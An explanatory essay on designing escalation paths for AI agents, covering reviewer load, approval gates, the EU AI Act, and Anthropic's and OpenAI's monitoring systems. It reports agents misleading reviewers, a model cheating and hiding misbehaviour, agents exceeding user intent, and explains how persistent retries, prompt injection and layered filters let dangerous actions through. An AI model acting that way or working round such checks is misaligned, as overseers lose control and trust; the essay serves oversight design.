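# Designing escalation paths for AI systems without overloading the humans at the top

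## What an escalation is and how a reviewer becomes overloaded

An escalation is a request or warning that an AI agent, an automatic filter or a person passes to someone with more authority. Organisations that run AI agents use escalations to keep certain decisions with people, such as whether to make a large payment, whether to change a live database, and what to do when something has gone wrong. However, a company can start a hundred more agents in an afternoon, much faster than it can find people to answer their escalations. An escalation path is the set of rules for coping with that mismatch. The rules specify what is escalated, to whom, how fast, and what happens if nobody answers.

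Most current agents consist of a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, and software that lets the model act. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, defines such an agent as one that repeatedly plans a step, acts with its tools, and observes the outcome. In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) contrasts agents with ordinary software: "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal." Because the agent works out its steps as it goes, nobody can review them beforehand and mark the dangerous ones, so someone has to write rules for when it must stop and ask. Foster describes the tradeoff in every such rule: interrupting a person causes delay and takes up their attention, while letting the agent decide alone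 carries some risk of an error that nobody can undo.

### What agents escalate and what monitors catch

An agent may ask for permission, ask a question, or report trouble. All three can look alike in an inbox, but the effect of not replying differs. An agent waiting for permission to send a payment sits idle. An agent unsure what its user meant can often guess and carry on, but it may do the wrong work. An agent that reports a failed backup, or another agent deleting files, may be able to keep working while the damage grows.

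Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked at why Claude Code, the company's coding agent, stopped itself in a sample of 500,000 completed turns. In 35% of cases it offered the user a choice between approaches. It needed diagnostic information or test results in 21%, clarification of a vague request in 13%, and credentials or access in 12%. Requests for approval before acting, probably what people first think of as human oversight, made up 11%. None of these five common reasons is a warning. Claude itself classified the cases, though, and they come from one product whose users are mostly programmers sitting at the screen. A fleet of agents that runs overnight might show quite a different mix of reasons.

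An agent can also misjudge when to ask. If it stops at every possible question, it loses most of the autonomy that makes it useful, as Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* points out, but if it never asks, it will misread what people wanted. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This suggests that it can recognise its own uncertainty to some extent, but Anthropic warns that it may still not be stopping at the right moments.

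A monitor is a separate program, often another AI model, that watches what agents do and alerts a person when something looks wrong, whether or not the agent has reported anything. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) classify an approval gate, where an agent must wait for a person to say yes, as control, because it works before or during the action. They classify anomaly detection that alerts a person as passive oversight, which prevents nothing unless that person then has some means of control. A permission request holds the action back until somebody answers, so a slow answer mostly delays the work. A monitor's alert usually arrives while the action is under way or after it is over, so a slow response reduces safety.

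A monitor can send reviewers very few alerts. IT Brief UK reported in March 2026 that OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reviewed tens of millions of sessions in five months and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them from the company's own tests. That is fewer than one alert per ten thousand sessions. A low count keeps reviewers' workload small, but it doesn't show how much the monitor missed. OpenAI partly addresses this by saying that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported.

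### The parts of an escalation path

*SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a design for governing agents while they run, gives a complete example of an escalation path. A company's purchasing agent prepares an order of €50,000 or more. The amount is the trigger, which software can check instantly and without interpretation. The system suspends the order and sends it to a named group, the procurement managers, where a manager has 600 seconds to approve, deny or change it. A changed order goes through the same checks again before anything happens. The system records which rule fired and what followed at each step. If no manager decides in time, the system denies the order. Denial is the safe default here, meaning what the agent does when its escalation gets no answer in time.

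The company sets the €50,000 figure and the 600-second time limit with its lawyers and the managers concerned. Neither number comes from Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which contains the duty of human oversight behind the example. Besanson bases the time limit on how long the action stays reversible, and concludes that an escalation path does not provide effective oversight if the typical wait is longer than that.

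Reviewer load is another reason to deny requests that go unanswered. If silence meant consent, the approval gate would stop working whenever reviewers were too busy to answer. Denial by default seems right for purchase orders. It is less obviously right when an agent asks permission to disconnect a hacked server from the network, because waiting is the harmful choice. In that case, the safe default is probably to act and report.

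### One reviewer and 120 agents

Suppose a firm runs 120 agents, each of which raises one request an hour, and a review takes two minutes on average. These figures are invented to give different designs a common starting point. One reviewer, the person who answers escalations, can clear 30 requests an hour, so the backlog grows by 90 an hour and reaches 720 after an eight-hour shift.

Load is the share of a reviewer's time that incoming escalations require. Here 240 minutes of review work arrive every 60 minutes, a load of 400%. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026), a simulation of software teams that mix people and agents, calculates the queue in the same way, by adding new escalations to the old queue and subtracting those that people resolved. In the simulation, agents also escalate more often as technical debt (the accumulated shortcuts and flaws in the code) builds up,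 so declining code quality adds to the reviewers' load.

Limiting reviewers' hours doesn't stop the backlog from growing. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a design for human review of AI output in fields where errors have serious consequences, shows this formally. A cap on review time guarantees that nobody works beyond it, which helps keep each review substantive, but the backlog can still grow without limit. The expected delay is the backlog divided by the rate at which people clear it, so a backlog of 720 requests cleared at 30 an hour means a delay of 24 hours.

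Below 100% load the queue settles down. Requests still wait, because they sometimes arrive while the reviewer is busy, and the simplest formula in queueing theory gives the average time before a review begins:

mean wait = load / (1 − load) × review time

The formula assumes that requests arrive at random and independently of one another, that one reviewer takes them in order, and that review times vary in a particular way, with many short reviews and a few long ones (an exponential distribution). With a two-minute review it gives these results:

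| Load | Requests an hour | Mean wait | Requests with no ruling after ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15 | 2 minutes | 8% |
| 80% | 24 | 8 minutes | 37% |
| 95% | 28.5 | 38 minutes | 78% |

Raising the load from 80% to 95% adds four and a half reviews an hour, but it also adds half an hour to the average wait. The last column applies Besanson's 600-second limit to the same queue and assumes, for simplicity, that expired requests keep their place in line. At 80% load, more than a third of requests expire even though the average wait is within the limit, so an organisation that checked only the average would think its escalation path worked.

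Four reviewers handling 120 agents would be at exactly 100% load, which is still too much because the queue never settles when escalations arrive at random. A fifth reviewer brings the load down to 80%. If each of the five has a separate queue for 24 agents, the mean wait is eight minutes. If they share one queue, the multi-reviewer formula that Besanson applies to escalations gives a mean wait of about one minute, because no reviewer sits idle while escalations are waiting. The drawback of a shared queue is that no single reviewer follows any particular agent.

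### Why real queues are worse

The simple formula is too optimistic about real reviewers in at least two ways. One is that review times can vary more than it assumes. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models the human review of AI work with a more general formula, in which the wait grows with both the average and the spread of review times. Suppose that 95 of every 100 requests take one minute and the other five take 21 minutes. The average is still two minutes, but at 80% load the mean wait rises from 8 minutes to 23. Bartolucci and Vivo expect a spread of this kind because most AI output passes a quick check, while the errors that slip through come back later as long repair jobs, often to the same people.

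The other concerns arrivals, which bunch around deadlines, shift changes and software releases. Bartolucci and Vivo account for this with an approximation by the mathematician John Kingman, which averages the irregularity of arrivals with that of review times. Purely random arrivals score 1 on its scale. If they score 5 instead, the mean wait triples, from 8 minutes to 24. The load has not changed, so a manager who looked only at how busy the reviewer was would see nothing wrong.

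Agents' requests probably bunch together more than people's do, because agents share so many causes of failure. One expired password or faulty update can stop all of them in the same minute. If a reviewer looks after 24 agents at 80% load and every agent raises one extra request at once, that adds 48 minutes of work, and the reviewer has only 12 spare minutes an hour. Clearing the backlog takes about four hours, unless the software can group the 24 requests as one problem and present it to the reviewer once. Kingman's approximation does not cover this case, because it treats the gaps between arrivals as independent.

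Congestion also changes how a reviewer handles each request. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, every minute spent on one item delays everything behind it, so a sensible reviewer who is short of time lets more items through unread. In one run, as risky drafts became more common and the queue more congested, the reviewer's threshold for checking a draft rose from about an 11% chance of error to about 33%. In many workplaces, busy periods such as the end of a quarter or an urgent legal review are also riskier, so checking would weaken when it was most needed. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from a real workplace. The reviewer in the model is perfectly rational and never tires, so approval fatigue, the decline in a reviewer's scrutiny as requests accumulate, would weaken checking further. Only experiments can measure by how much.

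### Three ways to fail

Reid and colleagues use the term "oversight saturation" for the general condition in which agents act faster and on a larger scale than their overseers can follow, with activity compounding as the number of agents grows. They mostly describe its effects on reviewers, who come to trust automated output and stop keeping their own picture of the task. Repeated approval requests wear down their scrutiny until they approve by reflex. Some reviewers disengage, and over time they may lose the skills needed to judge the work. Saturation can set in well before any particular failure gets through, so a record without failures is weak evidence that oversight is working.

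Reid and colleagues' main remedy is to treat reviewers' attention as a budget. An organisation sets a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer and each level of risk, and tracks measures such as the age of the queue, the time spent on each request and the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. When the load passes the maximum, the system has to slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. They leave the hard part, setting the maximum, to each organisation.

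Two of the most important failures in an escalation path are a single bottleneck and an alert flood. In a single bottleneck, every request goes through one person, so 120 agents stop when that person is asleep or in a meeting. The harm can grow faster than the queue. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) models a review centre for tasks that an AI system hands over to people, and in that model the cost of delay rises at least in proportion to the length of the queue. In an alert flood, alerts arrive faster than anyone can read and act on them, and the important one goes unread among hundreds of others.

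The usual remedies for bottlenecks and floods are more reviewers and more filters, which can leave nobody clearly in charge. Two reviewers may each assume that the other has dealt with a warning, or the warning may go to a committee in which no member has the power to stop the agent. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) stresses that an organisation has to assign people to oversight explicitly, train them, and give them both the understanding and the means to intervene. The worst case it describes is an arrangement that gives people responsibility without the power to prevent harm, and so creates an illusion of control. An escalation path needs to end with an accountable decision-maker, a named person who has the authority to decide and who answers for the result.

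### Four designs and what divides them

Four designs compete to meet these demands:

- A person approves each consequential action before the agent takes it.
- Software screens the agents' actions, lets some go ahead, blocks others, and sends only the exceptions to a person.
- A tiered chain of command, on the model of the emergency services, settles each matter at the lowest level that can handle it and passes up the rest.
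- People set limits in advance, on money or access for example, and agents decide for themselves inside those limits and stop when they reach them.

In the running example, requiring human approval for every request means paying for enough reviewers to handle all 120 requests an hour. Screening is meant to reduce the number that reach a reviewer. A chain of command spreads the requests over several levels. With preset limits, people make most of the decisions before the agents start work.

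Which of these designs is best depends on four questions. The first is how many agents one person can supervise. Research on span of control, the number of people or agents that report directly to one supervisor, is relevant here, and the case for approving every action depends heavily on the answer. The second is when more alerts make oversight worse. If this happens at a low volume of alerts, any design that errs on the side of telling people more risks making oversight worse. The third is whether the warnings that matter reach someone who can act, since a filter or a layer of management can drop them. The fourth is whether an organisation can share out its decisions and still have a clear decision-maker, since every design that relieves the person at the top has to share decisions with other people or with the agents themselves.

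## The case for a person approving each consequential action

The simplest of the four designs makes an agent wait for a person's approval before every consequential action. Its supporters point out that some actions can't be undone. An email can't be taken back once a customer has read it, and money paid to a fraudster is usually gone. Someone has to refuse such an action beforehand to prevent the loss, because a later review may find the mistake but comes too late to stop it.

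*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) explains why a person has to judge an agent's actions, and refuse them if necessary, as they happen. Since agents choose their own steps, nobody can test every sequence of actions in advance, and testing long sequences is expensive. Checking the finished output also misses errors. While it works, an agent may delete files without telling anyone, make an unauthorised payment or publish private data.

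If a person has to read every consequential request, the agents can go no faster than people can read. Mitchell and colleagues ask developers to give the needs of human overseers the same importance as the agents' capabilities. They don't explicitly propose a speed limit, but a limit on the agents seems to follow where the two conflict.

In the running example, 120 agents need five reviewers at 80% load. A firm with only one reviewer has to cut the fleet to 24 agents, or keep all 120 and slow each of them to one request every five hours. The slower rate might suit research agents, which read for hours between consequential actions, but it would be far too slow for agents that process refunds.

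### How an approval gate works

Software first has to identify which actions are consequential. It can classify them by how much harm they could do and whether they can be reversed. An agent that maintains a customer database might change a test copy freely but need approval to delete live records. The same command can fall into different classes at different firms, because a deletion is reversible if the firm has a recent backup and has checked that it works.

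Some risks come from combining powers in one agent. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes a "rule of 2" that the Spanish data protection authority adopted in February 2026. Under this rule, an agent without human oversight should do at most two of three things: process untrusted input, access sensitive data, and take action that affects individuals. An agent that reads incoming email, opens customer files and issues refunds without oversight does all three, so a stranger could hide instructions in an email and get the agent to carry them out. Requiring a person to approve each refund would provide the missing oversight.

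The gate then holds the action until somebody answers. The gate's software should be separate from the agent, because an agent that decides when to ask can also fail to ask. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "legal interlock" that checks each legally significant act against written rules before it happens. Only the interlock can issue an escalation, so the agent can't invent, suppress or bypass one.

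In Blycha and colleagues' design, the reviewer sees a specification of the exact act and the chain of authority behind it. An agent's own summary would be quicker to read, but Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents gave misleading accounts of what they had done. They also warn that people tend to agree with a recommendation if they see it before forming their own view. They suggest that reviewers record a decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, choose between several options instead of accepting or rejecting one, or answer a question such as what assumption the approval rests on.

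All of this takes time, and one extra minute per review would raise the load of a reviewer with 24 requests an hour from 80% to 120% of the time available.

Once the reviewer approves an act, the interlock carries out only that act. If the agent then changes the recipient of a payment, it has to request approval again. The interlock records which agent acted, which version of the rules applied, the verdict, the time, a cryptographic fingerprint of the data involved, and the name of the person who approved the act.

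Many firms will want to collect approvals in a chat program instead. Salesforce, for example, has connected NVIDIA's agent software to Slack so that staff can approve an agent's request for more permissions there. Blycha and colleagues accept this for low-risk actions within one organisation. For anything riskier, they object that people can edit or delete messages, so the record of what someone approved may no longer match what the software enforced.

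### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Supporters of approval gates often point to Article 14, but it doesn't require a person to approve each action. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively while the systems are in use. The people assigned to this must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor its operation;
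- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse what it produces;
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight to match a system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Some systems might need only monitoring and a stop button, while others might need a person to approve each action. The article requires such approval outright only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This two-person rule does not apply to police, migration, border or asylum uses where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

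The European Union's rules for high-risk AI systems do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national supervision were running late. They take effect on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, in areas that the European Commission says include employment, education and critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts. A system already in service by the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Compliance guides written before the postponement give the old date of August 2026.

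Many agents will never come under Article 14. The AI Act doesn't define "agent", so an agent's classification depends on its purpose. In Nannini and colleagues' survey of common uses, an agent that screens job applicants is high-risk, but one that processes invoices is not, unless it also assesses creditworthiness. Besanson's purchasing agent, with its €50,000 trigger, would probably be exempt too, so a company would be adding an approval gate by choice.

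The wording of Article 14 of the EU AI Act makes it difficult to apply to high-risk agents. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that it assumes people can follow a system's behaviour in real time and can halt or reverse it. Both assumptions are less likely to hold when agents work at high speed and pass tasks to sub-agents. Suppose one agent cancels a supplier's contract, a second signs a replacement and a third moves the stock. Someone who stops the process right after the cancellation leaves the company without a supplier, so stopping is not always safe. An automatic stop is no easier, because somebody has to foresee the event that should trigger it.

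The Act also splits the duties awkwardly. The provider that builds a high-risk system must design it for oversight and tell the deployer, the organisation that uses it, what measures to take. The deployer must assign competent people and monitor the system, but Gardhouse and colleagues find no clear obligation for the deployer to implement the provider's oversight measures. The provider may also depend on another company's AI model without getting enough information about it to explain the agent's behaviour. Official guidance could settle some of this, but Nannini and colleagues found that the EU's AI Office had published none specifically on agents by early 2026. A firm can therefore cite Article 14 for the principle that people must be able to intervene, but it has to decide for itself where to require approval.

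### Keeping reviewers alert

Human approval is only as reliable as the person giving it, and Mitchell and colleagues think that approving actions makes people worse at it, or as they put it, "oversight degrades the overseer." They build on what Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less ready the operator is to take over when it fails.

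Their evidence comes mostly from older kinds of automation, early studies of chatbots, and programmers' accounts of their own boredom. It makes the decline plausible but doesn't show how quickly it happens in people who approve agents' requests all day. Some readers will expect reviewers to adapt, just as people learned when to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives the user results to evaluate, while an agent takes actions the user has to authorise, often in the middle of a long plan.

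Many of their remedies are ordinary workplace rules:

- Shifts divide long or high-stakes oversight among several people, and enforced breaks interrupt long sessions.
- Rotation moves reviewers between tasks, or between versions of the same task with and without AI.
- Regular practice without AI preserves the expertise that reviewers need to judge an agent's work.
- Planted test cases, which they call canaries, are known errors inserted into the agent's output. A reviewer who misses one may need a break, a different task or retraining.
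- Role separation keeps the approval away from anyone who benefits from it, and the organisation drops output targets that reward quick approvals.

Unlike pop-up questions and warnings, these rules don't depend on tired people noticing that they are tired, because a rota ends their shift at a set time.

Mitchell and colleagues would also measure how people review. If review times fall while the approval rate stays the same, reviewers may be paying less attention. They admit that this is workplace surveillance and that an employer could use the data to judge performance. Reviewers who know that the firm tracks review times can also easily game the measure by leaving each request open for thirty seconds before clicking yes.

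Poor approvals may do harm beyond the action approved. Developers often train AI systems on human feedback, and if they count every approval as a success, training can favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. The next generation of agents would then be harder to oversee. Mitchell and colleagues describe this as a potential feedback loop and propose checking approvals against independent measures of review quality. One such measure would be how many planted errors reviewers catch.

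The workplace rules are expensive, though. Suppose the 120 agents run day and night. Keeping five reviewers on duty takes 840 hours a week, or 21 people working 40 hours each. A ten-minute break every hour cuts the requests a reviewer can answer at 80% load from 24 an hour to 20. Adding one planted test for every 20 real requests raises the total from 120 an hour to 126. The firm now needs seven reviewers on duty, and if each employee also spends one day a week practising without AI, it needs 37 people, before allowing for holidays and sickness. Mitchell and colleagues don't estimate the cost of their measures or report a trial of them together, so nobody knows how much better the 37 people would review requests than the original 21.

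### Regulating the rate of escalation

Another way to protect reviewers is to limit what reaches them, which is one purpose of the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA) proposed by Blycha and colleagues. An organisation registers each agent and gives it a mandate, a legal document that software can also enforce. For each act, AULA's interlock returns one of four verdicts: allow, deny, escalate to the responsible person, or forward to another part of the system that holds the relevant rules. Only escalations require that person's attention.

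The mandate also limits the rate of escalation. If the agent escalates more than the organisation's staff can review, the interlock narrows what the agent may do or requires a second approver. Unlike a limit in ordinary queue management, this one is part of the agent's legal authority.

A firm with one reviewer might limit its fleet of 120 agents to 24 escalations an hour, which the agents would use up in the first 12 minutes. If the firm has set the software to deny actions outside the narrower scope, the queue stays short but some legitimate work stops. If the software sends those actions to the reviewer instead, the reviewer gets even more requests.

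Requiring a second approver doesn't relieve the pressure on reviewers, because it doubles the review work. Five reviewers at 80% load would go to 160%. A second approver makes sense for a few suspicious requests, where a careless approval would do serious harm. The proposed narrowing helps when there are too many requests.

AULA also deals with agents that create more agents, which could otherwise multiply escalations faster than anyone can review them. The organisation decides in advance how many copies an agent may make and how many further generations those copies may produce. It limits the escalation rate for the collection as well as for each member, so an agent can't get more of the reviewer's time by making copies. If the collection exceeds its limit, the interlock can suspend further copying until the responsible person has caught up. No agent may approve a request from a copy it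 made. The individual limits seem important because, without them, one faulty agent could use up the collection's allowance and bring restrictions on the other 119.

The proposal leaves open whether reports of trouble should count towards the limit. Counting them would slow the agents down when something may be wrong, which is often sensible, but it would also give a manager with output targets a reason to discourage reports.

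Blycha and colleagues expect the number of escalations to fall over time. They would train a machine-learning component on the responsible person's past decisions. The component could refuse an act or ask for further approval, but it could never approve anything. Where the person consistently approves one kind of act, it could propose a rule allowing such acts in future, which the person would decide on once. This is a sensible way to remove pointless requests, provided that the person actually considered the earlier ones. If they approved those out of habit, the component would propose a rule allowing acts that they had never properly reviewed.

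AULA is still a design, and Blycha and colleagues list empirical testing of it as an open question. The nearest test they cite is by Kereopa-Yorke and Praino, who put fixed rules around four AI models that answered public-sector questions. The rules improved every model across about 12,600 responses, but Kereopa-Yorke and Praino limit their recommendations to single answers and exclude agents. Blycha and colleagues concede that their architecture can't control how carefully a person considers a request.

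### From single commands to whole plans

Critics say that approval fatigue makes approval a formality. Gardhouse and colleagues note that effective oversight can also be costly and can undermine the main commercial attraction of agents, which is that they work on their own.

The best reply is that people should approve whole plans instead of single commands. A reviewer can tell little from a command to delete a folder by itself, but one who sees it as step six of a plan to move the company's files can ask whether step five checks the new copy. Mitchell and colleagues recommend a related practice, batch review, in which the agent finishes a logical unit of work and shows the reviewer all the changes together. It suits work that stays reversible until someone releases it, such as changes to a separate copy of a program, but a person has to approve payments and emails before the agent sends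 them.

Plans could cut the workload considerably. Suppose each plan covers ten of the actions that used to need separate approval and takes six minutes to read. The 120 agents then produce 12 plans an hour, or 72 minutes of reading. If one action in ten is irreversible and still needs its own two-minute review, that adds 24 minutes. Two reviewers at 80% load can do the work that used to need five. The saving is worthwhile only if the reviewers spend the full six minutes on each plan, because one careless approval now lets through a series of actions.

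An agent may also depart from its approved plan. If it meets an unexpected error in step four, it may improvise the remaining steps, which the reviewer has not approved. Yet Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced developers who treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. Plan approval therefore needs the safeguard that AULA applies to single acts, where the software carries out only what the person approved. Small departures, such as retrying a failed download, could go ahead, but a new recipient, a larger sum or an extra deletion would send the plan back to the reviewer. If agents often depart from their plans, much of the saving from plan approval disappears.

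## The case for automated screening with people handling exceptions

Approving whole plans gives reviewers less to read, but a person still has to look at all the consequential work. With automated screening, a person reviews only the exceptions.

Supporters argue that most requests are routine. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic thinks most of the prompts probably concern safe commands, but also that many users approve them by reflex. Both are reasons not to ask a person every time. Software also does not tire, and in Anthropic's tests it blocked dangerous commands far more often than human reviewers did.

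People's time is also scarce. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes large software organisations as short of reviewers even before agents began to propose changes. Jarmak would give each check to the simplest mechanism that can do it and have each layer pass on the evidence the next one needs. A person then sees only what software can't judge, along with the reasons why.

In the running example, suppose 5% of the 120 requests an hour reach a person. Those six requests take 12 minutes to review, so the load is 20% and the mean wait is half a minute. One reviewer can handle this easily, whereas having people approve every request took five reviewers.

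The drawback is that the filter misses some dangerous requests. If one request in 200 is dangerous and the filter catches nine in ten of those, a dangerous request gets through about every 17 hours, or ten times a week if the agents run day and night. A firm could tolerate ten overwritten drafts a week, but probably not ten payments to fraudsters.

### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Auto mode replaces most of Claude Code's permission prompts with an automatic check before each action. It has been the default for new sessions on several subscription plans since August 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the software decides which actions to check. File reads and searches go ahead because they can't change anything, and edits to files inside the project go ahead because the user can review them later in the version history. All other actions, including operating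 system commands, web requests and the creation of sub-agents, go to a classifier, an AI model that allows or blocks them.

Users can write rules that let certain actions skip the classifier. Auto mode ignores any rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, since the most damaging commands would otherwise go unchecked.

The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also removes the contents of files and web pages, where a stranger could plant instructions. As a result, the classifier sometimes lacks facts it needs. If an agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked the job up or invented it.

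The agent still reads those files and web pages, so a separate program scans them and warns the agent about anything that looks like an attempt to hijack it. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired to test this defence, made 720 such attempts against each of three Claude models, and none succeeded with auto mode on. However, only about 0.09% succeeded when the models had no safeguards beyond their training, so that training accounts for most of the resistance.

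More than twenty default rules tell the classifier what to block. They fall into four groups:

- destroying data or sending it outside the organisation;
- weakening security, for example by switching off logging;
- trusting something without good reason, such as running code from an unknown source;
- skipping review on shared systems, or changing work that belongs to other people.

At first the classifier treats only the user's current code repository as trusted. A firm can add its own servers and storage so that routine transfers between them aren't mistaken for leaks.

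Many of these actions are fine if the user asked for them, so the classifier also has to judge consent. It treats anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asked an agent to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of the code. The agent listed the branches on the shared server and tried to delete a batch, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Auto mode would block that deletion because the request was vague and the action irreversible.

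Anthropic designed the classifier to block some actions even when the user consents, such as sending private code or passwords to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Organisations can add their own prohibitions, which apply regardless of what their staff ask for.

### What happens after a block

A block usually doesn't interrupt anyone. The agent receives the reason for the refusal and an instruction to look for a safer route and not to work around the block. For example, it might delete only the file it created instead of emptying the whole folder. At Gusto, a payroll company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions include at least one block.

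Sometimes the agent has to ask a person how to proceed. In a case inside Anthropic, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, and Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt and prompted the user to choose the next step.

After the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions. If no user is present, it ends the session instead. These limits matter because an agent that keeps trying to do something the user wouldn't want has another chance to get past the classifier with each attempt. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier missed 17% of real cases in which an agent overstepped. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of success, a persistent agent would get through 43% of the time before its third block. The real figure is probably lower, since the classifier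 should treat similar attempts similarly, but without a limit the agent would almost certainly succeed eventually.

Auto mode also checks work that one agent passes to another. Inside a sub-agent, the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so a task the user never wanted would look authorised. The classifier therefore examines the instruction before the sub-agent starts. When the sub-agent finishes, the classifier reads the sub-agent's whole history and attaches a warning to the results if something looks wrong.

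Anthropic doesn't present auto mode as a complete replacement for human approval. It still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### How OpenAI monitors its internal agents

OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents mostly reviews their actions afterwards. An AI model reads the record of a session, rates the severity of anything suspicious, and alerts people to the more serious cases. The monitor raised roughly 1,000 moderate alerts in five months, or about seven a day. IT Brief UK reported that the Safety Oversight team and the Security Incident Response and Investigation team reviewed them. No real session reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious misbehaviour such as coherent scheming, where an AI consistently and secretly pursues a goal of its own.

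In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted this monitoring in OpenAI's favour. OpenAI had shared incidents in which a new model cheated and concealed misbehaviour. METR reasoned that if the company could catch those, it would probably catch something worse, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. That reasoning depends on worse behaviour being about as easy to see, and METR noted that the misbehaviour OpenAI caught was fairly overt.

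OpenAI has since changed who responds and how quickly. In July, its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described how a model built for long tasks misbehaved during internal use in ways that earlier tests didn't cover. OpenAI says it paused access, then added monitoring of whole sessions and gave users more control. IT Brief UK reported that if the monitor pauses a session, the user reviews the case and decides whether the model should continue. Users know best what they asked for, but they also want the work finished, which is a reason to send serious cases to someone else.

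OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August 2026 after a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, set out a new procedure for alerts. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting something concerning. In the most serious cases, when the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

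The agent is therefore stopped when there is doubt, which is a sensible safe default for research work. Stopping the agent also makes the alert useful as a control, since Jarmak warns that a review can record a rejection without preventing the rejected action from running. If each of the two steps takes the full half hour, the agent can continue for an hour. That may be soon enough to end a slow search through internal systems, but it is much too late to stop an agent from copying a password.

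The August version also uses small detectors to inspect the model's internal activity at every word or word fragment it produces. They pass possible problems to AI investigators, which use more computing power to examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. OpenAI estimates that all this adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitors.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes a system of four automated layers followed by a human response. The layers are activation probes, which monitor internal activity, a model that reviews what was flagged, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation. OpenAI says it checks the monitors by testing them on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, auditing current internal traffic, and having people try to defeat them.

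More layers should mean fewer false alarms for the response teams, but each layer can also dismiss a real problem. If each of the four layers passed on 95% of real problems, and their mistakes were independent, only about 81% would reach a person.

The volume of monitored work is growing too. In September OpenAI extended monitoring to customers' use of its GPT-6 Astra model with tools. A filter that flags one session in 10,000 produces 1,000 alerts from ten million sessions and 100,000 from a billion, so a flagging rate that works for monitoring a company's own staff may be far too high for monitoring its customers.

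### Thresholds and false alarms

Many filters score each action by how dangerous it looks, and block it or alert someone if the score reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more dangerous actions but also flags more harmless ones, and raising it does the reverse. To reduce both misses and false alarms, developers have to improve the filter itself.

The two stages of auto mode's classifier show this tradeoff, although the second stage examines actions more closely rather than simply moving a threshold. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. When Anthropic ran it on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, it flagged 8.5% of the harmless ones. It missed 6.6% of the dangerous actions in a separate set of 52 real cases where the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

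In the second stage, the model reasons about each flagged action before deciding. This cuts false alarms to 0.4% but raises misses to 17%, because the second stage can wrongly clear flagged actions and can't catch those the first stage missed. The 17% is about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

How many alerts are genuine also depends on the base rate, the share of all actions that are dangerous. Suppose that agents take 100,000 actions, of which 100 are dangerous, and that a person spends two minutes on everything the filter flags. Anthropic's error rates then give these results:

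| Filter | Dangerous actions caught | Dangerous actions missed | False alarms | Share of alerts that are genuine | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 93 | 7 | 8,492 | 1% | 286 hours |
| Both stages | 83 | 17 | 400 | 17% | 16 hours |

With both stages, the filter classifies 99.6% of harmless actions correctly, yet five out of six alerts are false. There are 999 harmless actions for every dangerous one, so even a tiny error rate on the harmless actions produces more alerts than the dangerous ones do. If only one action in 10,000 were dangerous, 2% of the alerts would be genuine.

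The first stage alone catches ten more dangerous actions than the two stages together, but it takes 270 more hours of review, or 27 hours for each extra action caught. That is worthwhile if the action would have wiped a customer database, but not if it would have wasted an afternoon of someone's work. A firm should therefore use a lower threshold for actions that could do great harm, and it may be simplest to block a few kinds of action entirely.

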